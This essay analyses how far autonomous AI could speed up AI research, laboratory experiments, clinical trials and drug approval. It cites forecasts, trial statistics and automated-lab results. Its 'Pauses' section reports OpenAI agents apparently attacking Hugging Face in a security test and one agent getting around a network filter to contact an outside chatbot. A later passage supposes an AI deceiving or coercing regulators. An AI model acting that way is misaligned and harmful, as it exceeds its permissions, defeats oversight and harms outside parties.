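In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work under human supervision as of August, up from below 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact share may be unreliable, but measurement error is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI. The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, Amdahl's law gives a total speedup of about 1.35 times. In Jones's model, where the company can also move its budget to the remaining work, the speedup would be about 1.8 times. Both are less than a doubling, so the work that people still lead could explain why Anthropic didn't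 find one, and its absence is little evidence that computing power is the limit.

Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, although OpenAI reported generally rising success rates. His reading is a useful check on measures such as lines of code, which can rise without better research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but much more than the volume of code would have to change for the pace of discovery to rise eightfold.

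### Pauses

In the summer of 2026, AI companies also slowed their own research for safety reasons. OpenAI found in July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI later paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in higher-risk training environments.

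In September, an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. A pause this broad stops both the AI models that do research and their experiments, so adding researchers or chips would not help.

Short pauses would not change a fast forecast much. If AI made research ten times faster but a company stopped work for two weeks out of every eight, its average pace would still be 7.5 times the original. An open-ended pause could cancel the speedup, and OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. In both OpenAI incidents, agents did things nobody had authorised. Greater autonomy could therefore cause more pauses, unless companies get better at controlling their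 agents.

Public opposition can limit computing power more directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI research depends on ever-larger experiments, delays in building data centres would slow it even after AI could do all the thinking.

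## Could autonomous AI speed up laboratory experiments?

An AI company that needs more experiments can buy chips or test its ideas on smaller models. Biologists, chemists and materials scientists have fewer ways to speed up their experiments, because they must wait for cells to grow, animals to age and materials to wear out. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) likewise says that progress in biology "runs through the lab". How much autonomous AI would speed up laboratory science therefore depends on how much of the delay comes from thinking rather than from experiments.

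### How long an experiment takes

Some laboratory experiments are quick. PoLARIS, an automated laboratory from North Carolina State University and Brown University, made and measured 120 samples of a nanomaterial in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية* (2026).

Experiments on living things take longer. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, McCarty writes that the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes at best and human cells about once a day. Growing a culture a thousandfold requires ten divisions, which take *E. coli* a little over three hours and human cells about ten days. Cloning a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which most experiments in molecular biology require, takes up to a week. Amodei writes that animal experiments take months or more and that experiments on people often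 take years.

| Experiment | Time for one round | Rounds that fit into a year, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Making and measuring a nanomaterial sample | 6 minutes | About 88,000 |
| Making a protein in a cell-free mixture | 20 hours | About 440 |
| Cloning DNA and inserting it into cells | Up to a week | 52 or more |
| Animal experiment | Months or more | A few at most |
| Study of ageing over a mouse's lifetime | Two years or more | Less than one |

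AI research has slow experiments too, since training a large new model often takes months. Spreading a training run over more chips can shorten it, but adding incubators does not make cells divide faster. Materials scientists face the same problem as biologists when they study how something ages. Testing whether a battery lasts ten years takes ten years, unless heat or heavy use can imitate the wear faithfully.

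Better methods can shorten some of these times. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli* with *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or cloning DNA without living cells, either of which could save a day or two per experiment. Replacing experiments with a computer model of a cell would save far more time, but he argues that building the model will take many real experiments. Biologists cannot yet reliably predict even whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli*.

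### Amodei's case for a tenfold gain

Amodei accepts these limits but still expects biology to go about ten times faster, because he attributes more than half of its progress to about one major discovery a year. Most of these discoveries are tools. Besides CRISPR, his examples include genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope, and optogenetics, which makes nerve cells fire when light shines on them.

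If these discoveries come ten times faster but cause only half of the progress, and the other half continues at its present pace, biology as a whole goes 5.5 times faster. Amodei gets a tenfold speedup overall by claiming that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries. But by his own account, biologists have been improving CRISPR since its invention, to reach particular types of cell and avoid editing the wrong gene, and doctors need those improvements to use it safely. If progress requires both new tools and this later work, the harmonic average from Jones's model is a better guide, and it gives a speedup of only 1.8 times.

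The same few people often make several of these discoveries, and Amodei infers from this that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Another possible explanation is that a scientist who makes one major discovery then gets more money, better students and earlier access to new instruments, all of which help with the next. AI would have the skill without these advantages. Amodei's observation that many successful projects were small and poorly regarded counts against this explanation, because it suggests that large resources were not essential.

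A more serious weakness in Amodei's claim that many discoveries could have come earlier is that his list contains only successes, and most successes look overdue in hindsight. CRISPR took 25 years to become a general editing tool, but everyone now knows that it works. Suppose that 1,000 neglected ideas once looked as promising as CRISPR and ten of them would have worked. An AI system that could not tell them apart would need 1,000 sets of experiments to find the ten. One that could narrow the list to 50 without losing any of the ten would need only a twentieth as much laboratory work. So the argument requires either AI with unusually good judgement, which the agents tested in 2026 did not show, or laboratories with a lot of spare capacity. A fair test would start from all the ideas biologists were discussing in, say, 1990, including the failures, and check how many of the good ones an expert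 could have picked out at the time.

The delays in Amodei's examples also had different causes. For part of CRISPR's 25 years, biologists may have lacked other things they needed, such as enough sequenced genomes to compare. Amodei blames the mRNA vaccine delay on a lack of support from other scientists. More talent would not have fixed that if the same people still decided which projects to fund.

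His last premise is that many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on each other, so AI could work on them at the same time. At one major discovery a year, a century of progress contains about 100. If each takes at least two years of experiments, all 100 can be made within ten years only if no chain of dependent discoveries is longer than five. The real chains are hard to measure. For example, gene editing is much more useful to someone who can already sequence a genome, but better microscopes did not depend on either.

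Amodei concedes that, within a single discovery, researchers have to repeat some experiments an "irreducible" number of times because logic alone cannot supply the answers. Suppose a project needs ten rounds, and each round takes four weeks to grow the cells and four weeks to plan and analyse the experiment, for a total of 80 weeks. If AI makes the planning and analysis instant, the project takes 40 weeks. If AI also designs experiments informative enough that five rounds suffice, it takes 20. A tenfold speedup would mean finishing in eight weeks, which is only two rounds at four weeks each. Amodei suggests in a footnote that AI could learn more from the first round so that the second can focus on the key questions. His forecast for any one project therefore depends on how many rounds good design can eliminate, although AI could also increase the number of discoveries by running many projects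 at once.

### Fourteen tasks of a medical scientist

Erdil and Barnett's list of 14 tasks for medical scientists supports a more cautious view. They judged that just six require only abstract reasoning. The tasks come from O*NET, a survey of American occupations, and Erdil and Barnett say in their Epoch AI article that they "guessed" the labels. The table below divides the other eight, also by judgement, into tasks that clearly need hands or instruments and tasks that mix thinking with laboratory work.

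| What the task needs | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Reasoning alone, according to Erdil and Barnett (6) | Standardising doses and manufacturing procedures; teaching; writing articles; applying for grants; working with health departments and industry on standards; advising doctors and researchers |
| Hands or instruments (3) | Handling toxic materials safely; preparing and analysing tissue and cell samples; using equipment such as electron microscopes |
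| A mixture (5) | Evaluating the effects of drugs and microorganisms; planning and directing studies; developing methods and instruments; studying health and physiology; investigating the causes and spread of disease |

Amodei's powerful AI would do the thinking in the five mixed tasks and have robots or people do the rest. It would be unable to do three of the 14 tasks alone, or eight if the mixed tasks are included. Amodei and his critics could therefore give very different figures for the same AI system.

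The six tasks that need only reasoning also include surprisingly little research. If AI took over teaching, grant applications and advice, scientists would have more time for experiments, but none of those tasks produces an experimental result. The content of the six tasks supports Erdil and Barnett's conclusion better than the count does.

O*NET rates how important each task is, not how long it takes or what it costs. Its tasks are also very broad, so investigating the cause of a disease could mean an afternoon's work or a whole career. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* later made the same criticism of using the survey to track the automation of AI research. Erdil and Barnett also had GPT-4.5 label the tasks of 12 research occupations. It labeled many as requiring physical presence or complex use of a computer, but these labels are a model's guesses.

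### What automated laboratories have achieved

By 2026, several laboratories were using AI to choose experiments and robots to carry them out. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes one of the largest projects, in which OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method uses material extracted from cells to make proteins without growing living cells for each batch. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots prepared and tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. After six rounds and 29,527 different mixtures, a test protein cost $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published method.

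The AI's share of the saving is hard to determine. After the third round, people switched to a different DNA template, improved the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper that described the $698 method. Costs and yields improved sharply in the next round. The $422 result came from small tubes that staff tested by hand, and it applies to one protein. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes the project's limitations as significant.

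The project took six months, but each mixture needed only about 20 hours to react, so six consecutive rounds could have taken five days. Between rounds, the robots worked through 480 plates of samples, and staff adjusted chemical solutions to reduce precipitation and make dispensing more accurate, bought new chemicals that GPT-5 suggested, and prepared better ingredients. Mixtures sometimes sat for longer than intended because the laboratory was busy. The reactions therefore accounted for very little of the six months, and more robots and better organisation could have removed much of the rest.

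OpenAI's June 2026 project with Molecule.one gave the AI more choice over the research question. GPT-5.4 picked a reaction that chemists use to build drug-like molecules and proposed that a mild oxidant would improve it. According to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand, and 11 gave better yields than before. People had written the prompts, approved the experiments and made small corrections. The evidence that the result is new comes through Molecule.one, which wants to sell the system. Its chief executive said four outside chemists had confirmed that the result was new enough to publish.

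The robots ran 10,080 reactions in three months. XYZ's *Polski startup chwali się przełomem w wykorzystaniu AI w nauce* reports that this is more than a chemist doing three a day could manage in a decade. But the project had just two rounds, so the AI used results to plan new experiments only once. The number of experiments in an announcement can be a poor guide to how often the system could learn from them.

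| Project | Experiments | Rounds | Time | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoLARIS | 120 samples | Up to 120 | 12 hours | Chose the ingredients and the goal |
| Google DeepMind and Molecule.one | 487 reactions | 3 | 31 days | Adjusted the plans and found out why the first round failed |
| OpenAI and Molecule.one | 10,080 reactions | 2 | 3 months | Approved and corrected experiments, and repeated some by hand |
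| OpenAI and Ginkgo | 29,527 mixtures | 6 | 6 months | Loaded supplies, improved the ingredients and ran the final tests |

Even instant planning would have saved almost no time in Google DeepMind and Molecule.one's search for a new way to join carbon atoms. IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* reports that the AI planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes on 12 October 2026. The robots started two days later, and the analysis was ready about six days after that.

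Better thinking beforehand could have saved more than a week. Chemists discovered that two ingredients in nearly all 384 experiments were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI had foreseen. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that after they replaced one of them, 37 of the next 96 reactions worked, and then six of the last seven did. The AI had also misread some of the papers it cited. A more capable AI scientist might have spotted the incompatibility and avoided most of the first round.

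Robots can do much of the handling in a laboratory. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, can run more than 20 types of instrument. 中村 (2026) explains in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that it used 11,382 instrument operations to store data in DNA and read them back without error. People had set up the laboratory for this kind of work, but during the run they only restocked supplies and maintained the equipment. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) reports that AutoDNA ran concurrent procedures 3.2 times faster, probably because it kept the instruments busy rather than because it sped up the chemistry.

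Robots still have trouble with less predictable work. AutoLabs, a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reliably produced instructions that a robot could load for four of five test experiments, but the robot fully carried out only two, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months on a failing project before finding that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling a reaction. A robot would have to pick up the dish and notice an oily film to find such a fault, and an AI scientist that saw only the measurements might spend months revising its theory instead.

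The September 2026 survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes the evidence from autonomous laboratories as "bounded". A system can follow a procedure correctly, measure accurately and draw a consistent conclusion while investigating the wrong question. It can also generate far more questions than a laboratory can test. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, the AI scientist for yeast research at Chalmers produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids, and the team selected some hypotheses, involving five of the amino acids, for experiments.

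None of these projects used animals. Most of them also improved a known process, while Amodei's argument is about discovering new tools. The carbon-bond reaction comes closest to a new tool, because other chemists could use it to make many different molecules. Its reagent also costs less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative, but according to Inc. Russia, nobody has tested the method at industrial scale.

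### AI as an adviser to inexperienced people

Where there are no robots, Amodei expects AI to direct people. The best experiment on how much AI helps people at the laboratory bench is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model how researchers build a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025.

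Only four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and succeeded about six days sooner on average. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

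So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

The trial is good evidence that access to an AI model does not quickly make beginners competent laboratory workers, but it is weaker evidence about AI that directs research. The participants decided what to ask, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture, so the models often had no images of what was going wrong. An autonomous AI scientist would more likely direct trained technicians, watch through cameras and give instructions without waiting for a question. The trial also did not test AI with robots, and its models were more than a year old by late 2026.

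### Thinking, handling and waiting

Autonomy, robots and new experimental methods each remove different delays.

| Delay | What could remove or shorten it |
|---|---|
| Planning experiments and analysing results | Autonomous AI |
| Rounds wasted on a mistake that an expert could have foreseen | AI with better judgement |
| Mixing, moving and measuring samples | Robots |
| Restocking, repairs and unexpected faults such as the gasket | Robots with better hands and senses |
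| Growth, ageing and slow reactions | Neither AI nor robots directly, only a faster method |
| Waiting for one result before designing the next experiment | Neither, though better design could reduce the number of rounds |

How much these changes would help depends on how much of a project is spent waiting for reactions to run or animals to age. In the Ginkgo project, the reactions needed as little as five days out of six months. With perfect AI and enough robots to test every mixture in a round at once, the project could in principle have gone more than 30 times faster. But if a study of ageing in mice takes three years, and the mice take two and a half of those to age, the same AI and robots would make it only 1.2 times faster.

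Two forecasters could agree about autonomy and robots but still expect very different progress against ageing if they disagree about whether treatments can be tested faster. Amodei guesses that the most important need in ageing research may be reliable biomarkers, measurements that would show early whether a treatment is slowing ageing. Biomarkers could save years of waiting in every later study, but to check that they are reliable, researchers would first have to follow some animals or people long enough to see how they aged.

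## Would autonomous AI shorten clinical trials, approval and adoption?

Before a treatment that works in mice can help many patients, its developers must test it in people, a regulator must approve it, and insurers, doctors and patients must accept it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) estimates that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from idea to pharmacy. Amodei forecasts cures as well as discoveries, so his forecast depends on how many of those years AI can remove.

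### From candidate to medicine

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows what AI can already do at the start of this process. The disease stiffens the lungs, and patients typically live only two to four years after diagnosis, according to PharmaVoice. AI picked the drug's biological target and designed the molecule. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, reports that going from the target to a candidate ready for final safety tests before human trials took 18 months, compared with three to four years by traditional methods.

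Human trials come next. Phase 1 trials are small and mainly check safety. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and regulators require large Phase 3 trials to confirm it. In the table below, the time for the first trial in people comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026), the Phase 2 success rate from PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*, the Phase 3 success rate from Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, and the total time from Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

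| Stage | Typical time | Share of drugs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Up to 2 years in the United States | About 60%, together with the regulator's final decision |
| Phase 2 | Depends on the disease | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Depends on the disease; 3 to 5 years for osteoporosis | 58% |
| All human testing and review | 7 to 8 years | 10% to 12% |

Teslo puts the overall success rate at about 10%. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* puts it at about 12% and says it has changed little in decades. The 60% in the first row follows from the other figures if the overall rate is 10%.

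If human testing and review take six years of a ten-year project, making everything else instant would speed up the project only 1.7 times. The length of trials and review also affects which drugs could reach patients within Amodei's deadline of 5 to 10 years. If they took seven and a half years, powerful AI would have to find a drug in its first two and a half years to meet even the ten-year limit. If they took only one year, any drug it found in the first nine years would arrive in time.

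AI could also find many more drug candidates at once. Ten times as many candidates would eventually produce ten times as many new medicines a year at the same success rate, even if each took as long as before. But someone would have to pay for the trials and find the patients. KSL reports that the industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, so ten times as many trials would cost about $1.4 trillion at present prices. Money is already a limit. In Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, recalls offering an exciting candidate to a pharmaceutical company, which replied that it already had "more good drugs discovered than we can afford to prosecute".

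### Where the years go

Biology sets part of a trial's length. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial in China lasts 52 weeks, and its developers cannot learn after one month how patients' lungs will be after a year. Recruitment adds more time. If ten hospitals each enrol five patients a month, a trial of 1,000 people takes 20 months to fill, and treating the last patient for a year brings the total to 32 months. If AI matched patients to the trial so well that enrolment was instant, the trial would still take 12 months.

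Statistics determine how many people a trial needs. Teslo's example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Fractures are infrequent and unpredictable, so a Phase 3 trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. A standard formula relates the size of such a trial to how well the drug works. If half the participants get the new drug, the number of fractures the trial has to observe is roughly:

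Fractures needed = 42 / (ln r)²

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and r is the fracture risk on the new drug divided by the fracture risk in the comparison group. The number 42 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual significance level. The figures below assume that 2% of the comparison group break a bone each year.

| Reduction in fracture risk | Fractures needed | People needed for a three-year trial | Time needed with 15,600 people |
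|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 840 | 15,600 | 3 years |
| 50% | About 90 | 1,900 | 4 to 5 months |
| 80% | About 16 | 450 | 1 month |

A very effective drug therefore allows either a much smaller trial or a much shorter one. The last column assumes that everyone enrols at once and that the drug works immediately, which is unrealistic for a bone drug. A one-month trial would also miss any side effect that takes a year to appear.

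Administration accounts for the rest. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA review a drug's first human trial. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them, and the developer only has to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian hospitals can start giving patients a new drug in about half the time it takes in the United States.

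### Amodei's reply

Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, so a trial needs many patients to distinguish the benefit from chance and weigh it against side effects. Regulators move faster when a drug works very well, he argued, citing the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which they approved in about nine months. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he speculated that trials of AI-designed drugs might take one year.

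The formula supports Amodei's point about large effects, but the COVID vaccines also had advantages that most drugs lack. Infections were common and appeared within weeks, tens of thousands of people volunteered, and governments paid for manufacturing before the trial results were in. The nine months show how fast approval can be when the outcome appears quickly and governments treat the disease as an emergency, but neither condition holds for a drug that targets a disease that develops over decades.

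Teslo's main objection is that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass, but hospitals still have to recruit patients and follow them for just as long. She is right about a single drug with an effect of ordinary size, but failed drugs also delay treatment. If developers try three drugs one after another, each takes seven and a half years, and only the third works, patients wait more than 22 years for a treatment. If an AI system picked the right drug first, they would wait seven and a half years, even though no trial would be shorter. The gain disappears if developers can afford to test all three drugs at once.

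Osteoporosis is a harder case for Amodei. Tests on rats whose ovaries have been removed predict unusually well how a drug will work in women. As a result, 83.7% of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. But Teslo points out that only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development, because the trials cost so much. If AI made drugs more likely to succeed but not much more effective than existing ones, other diseases could also end up with few drugs in late-stage development.

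Amodei also hopes that better models of disease will replace some testing. In his 2026 essay, he suggests that AI could predict toxicity well enough to avoid testing in several animal species, choose doses more accurately, and simulate part of a trial's comparison group. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would require before accepting such methods, so that developers can use them as soon as they work. Otherwise, he expects AI to "jam or overload" the system with new drugs.

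Some companies already simulate whole trials. In July 2026, the start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials, and KSL reports that it was right about five of the six that had results by October. It correctly predicted that a Novartis muscular dystrophy drug would fail, but wrongly predicted that Novartis's heart drug pelacarsen would succeed. Coin flips would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time, so this is encouraging but not yet strong evidence.

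An imperfect simulation can help a company cancel a trial that would probably fail, but replacing the trial is much harder, especially for a drug that works in a new way. Teslo notes that most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from cells and animals, so they would need far more data from people to predict a trial's result with near certainty. Collecting those data would first require more small, early trials, which Teslo wants regulators to make easier to start.

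In the Petrie-Flom Center article, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi argue that the need for a trial in patients depends on how much uncertainty remains. Laboratory comparison can leave so little doubt about a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological medicine, that a trial adds almost nothing. But for an Alzheimer's drug that acts on a target nobody has tested in people, they say no algorithm's prediction, however confident, can replace a trial. Many of the cures Amodei expects would be closer to the Alzheimer's example, at least at first.

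### AI-discovered drugs in trials

As of October 2026, the FDA had not given full approval to any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 "AI-enabled" drugs that had entered human trials, 60 of which had completed Phase 1. The FDA does not record whether a developer used AI, so such counts depend on how much AI help qualifies a drug as "AI-enabled".

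Rentosertib completed a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients, and their lung capacity improved more at higher doses. Singh calls the result promising but says it needs confirmation in larger groups. IntuitionLabs (2026) gives 30 August 2026 as the estimated start date of the Phase 3 trial, so its first patients would not finish a year of treatment before late August 2027.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is further along. Talent500's *Takeda's AI-Designed Psoriasis Pill Delivers Strong Late-Stage Results* reports that the pill met its goals in two Phase 3 trials, and that more than half of the patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin by week 16. It also beat apremilast, an existing pill, according to Aigazine. Takeda planned to apply for approval in 2026. Psoriasis suits quick trials because doctors can see within weeks whether the skin is clearing. AI's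 contribution is uncertain, since Talent500 variously calls the pill AI-designed, AI-discovered and the product of AI-guided discovery.

Other projects have made less progress. The developers of DSP-1181, an earlier AI-designed drug, dropped it in 2022. Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug company, raised $5 billion in November 2026 with no drug in human trials (BioSpace, *Summit's rejection, Isomorphic's record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer's in the spotlight*). Santoro (2026) judges from early signs that investment has sped up the search for molecules but "barely touched the harder tests".

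PYMNTS reports that 45% of drugs from biotech companies built around AI advance from Phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry, though the data are limited. If the difference is real and success rates at the other stages stay the same, the overall success rate would rise from 10% to about 15.5%. Developers would then test six or seven candidates for each approved drug instead of ten, which would save a lot of money but wouldn't shorten any trial.

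People used AI as a tool in these projects, so the results are weak evidence about what an autonomous AI scientist could discover, but better evidence about how much time faster discovery saves. For rentosertib, AI saved about 1.5 to 2.5 years, or between a tenth and a quarter of the 10 to 15 years it usually takes to develop a drug. Rentosertib then entered the same sequence of trials as any other drug.

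### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

Drug regulators have begun to prepare for AI, mostly by deciding how to evaluate it. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance with seven steps for assessing whether an AI model is credible enough for a particular regulatory decision. The guidance does not cover AI that developers use only for early discovery. In December, the agency qualified its first AI tool for use in drug trials. The tool helps pathologists score liver biopsies and, as Singh points out, does not design drugs. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency have also published ten guiding principles for AI in drug development, according to PYMNTS.

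Other changes aim at delays that have little to do with AI. In June 2026, the US government announced Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to speed up drug development. As part of it, the FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) says some companies had been submitting more manufacturing data than a first human trial requires. Leaving out the excess can save them 6 to 12 months. In September, the FDA opened a pilot programme in which outside research institutions help companies prepare their applications and the agency reviews each part as soon as it is ready. The FDA expected to choose eight to ten pairs of companies and institutions by 18 December, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications*.

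Saving 6 to 12 months makes a ten-year project about 5% to 11% faster. These reforms mostly affect the period before the first human trial, so they don't shorten the long follow-up in Phase 3. The FDA's "plausible mechanism" pathway, which dates from November 2025, goes further by accepting a different kind of evidence. According to BioSpace's *FDA's latest rare disease framework seeks to prioritize consistency in flexibility*, the pathway is for diseases with so few patients that a randomised trial would not be feasible. The agency has made no comparable change for common diseases, where large trials are feasible.

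Teslo thinks regulators could save more time by accepting surrogate endpoints, measurements that reliably predict whether patients will benefit. Researchers can measure bone density, for example, much sooner than they can count fractures. She cites a 2015 study of cancer research which found that the FDA accepted short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but only about half of approvals for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. Faster trials can therefore change which diseases companies work on, as well as how soon each drug arrives.

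### From approval to routine use

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more delay after a technology works, and their main precedent is factory electrification. Inventors had electric motors by the 1880s, but *AI as Normal Technology* dates the gains in factory productivity to the 1920s. As O'Reilly recounts, the delay came from how factories were laid out. Steam-powered factories had one large central power plant, and owners who only switched it to electricity gained little. They gained much more once they put small motors on individual machines and rearranged the work around them.

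Clinical trials could follow the same pattern. Teslo expects today's AI to help in small ways, such as drafting documents, choosing hospitals and matching patients to trials. This is like replacing a factory's steam engine and leaving the rest of the factory as it was. In a redesigned system, hospitals might enrol patients continuously and drop weak treatments as results came in. Companies, hospitals and regulators would first have to agree on how to share data and who is responsible for errors.

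Safety demands add to the delay where mistakes can cause serious harm. In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides, Narayanan cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan observes that this growth does not seem to be due to any identified ability in which radiologists still beat AI.

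Amodei responds in *Machines of Loving Grace* that medicine has an unusually good record of adoption. He argues that drugs take too long to develop, but that people generally use them once they exist. This is a good reply for pills, which doctors can prescribe and patients can take without a hospital having to reorganise. The electrification comparison applies better to AI that reads scans or runs trials than to a drug that AI helped to find. But some treatments need new clinics or equipment, and Amodei acknowledges that people may distrust treatments that work.

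In their interview, Amodei and Patel disagreed about whether slow diffusion is "cope", an excuse for AI that is not yet good enough. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, presents a thought experiment in which nobody ever builds another frontier model. If people still kept finding valuable uses for the existing models for years, then slow adoption must have been holding back AI's effects. The commentary treats this as obvious, since even the best users miss much of what present models can do. But those users are free to do more with the models, whereas a hospital that wants to use an unapproved drug faces a legal barrier.

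### Who gets to decide

The main dispute is over how long that barrier would last once AI is very capable. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to overcome bureaucratic obstacles, partly by influencing the bureaucracies. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who treat artificial general intelligence as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

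AI could persuade regulators with better evidence or design a faster and safer trial system, but officials would still have to agree in either case. Companies can avoid some of the delay by running their first trials in Australia or China, as many already do, but the FDA still decides whether they can sell the drug in the United States. An AI system could also get a drug approved by deceiving or coercing officials, but a forecast that relied on this would be a forecast that people lose control of the decision.

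The FDA's choice of standard can decide whether a drug is approved. In November 2026, it rejected ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics and the Chinese company Akeso. IBTimes UK's *FDA Rejects Promising Lung Cancer Drug* (2026) reports that adding the drug to chemotherapy cut the risk of progression or death by 48%. Patients typically went 6.8 months before their cancer worsened, compared with 4.4 months on chemotherapy alone. But the FDA wanted proof that patients lived longer, and the trial did not show a statistically significant difference in survival. According to Summit, the agency had warned of this requirement in May 2025.

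By the formula for fractures, a trial needs to observe only about 100 cases of progression or death to detect a 48% reduction in them. Detecting the 26% reduction in deaths that a separate trial in China reported for the same drug requires about 460 deaths, which take much longer to accumulate. A more effective drug might have met the stricter standard sooner, so ability still matters. But no discovery about the molecule could settle whether delaying a cancer's growth is a good enough reason to approve a drug, because that depends on how much uncertainty patients should accept in exchange for earlier access and who should make that choice.

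People already disagree, regardless of AI, about how much risk patients should be allowed to take. In *Terminal Patients Need Better Access to Drugs and Clinical Trial Information* (2025), Seliger and Stillman argue that dying patients should be free to take greater risks with experimental drugs. Jake Seliger wrote most of the memo while terminally ill. He wanted regulators to leave more of the decision to patients, and more accurate predictions about the drugs would not have given him that right.

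Suppose, as an extreme case, that an AI system has predicted the results of 1,000 trials without error. One forecaster expects regulators to start approving drugs based on its predictions, because each further year of testing delays treatment that would save lives and teaches nobody anything. Another expects regulators to keep requiring trials, because the public wants evidence it can inspect and officials it can hold responsible. The two forecasters agree about what the AI can do but disagree about what people will let it decide, and perhaps about what people should let it decide. Narayanan asks in a set of slides whether legitimacy comes from "procedures or competence", and only someone who answers "competence" would expect a perfect record to be enough.

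Ability affects authority indirectly, because a long record of success earns trust, but that trust can come slowly. Teslo found that qualifying bone density as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. She blames scattered data, a lack of funding for work that would benefit every company, and a slow, opaque regulatory process, rather than a lack of scientific capability. An AI system could have analysed the data in an afternoon, but only after the companies that owned the data had agreed to share it.

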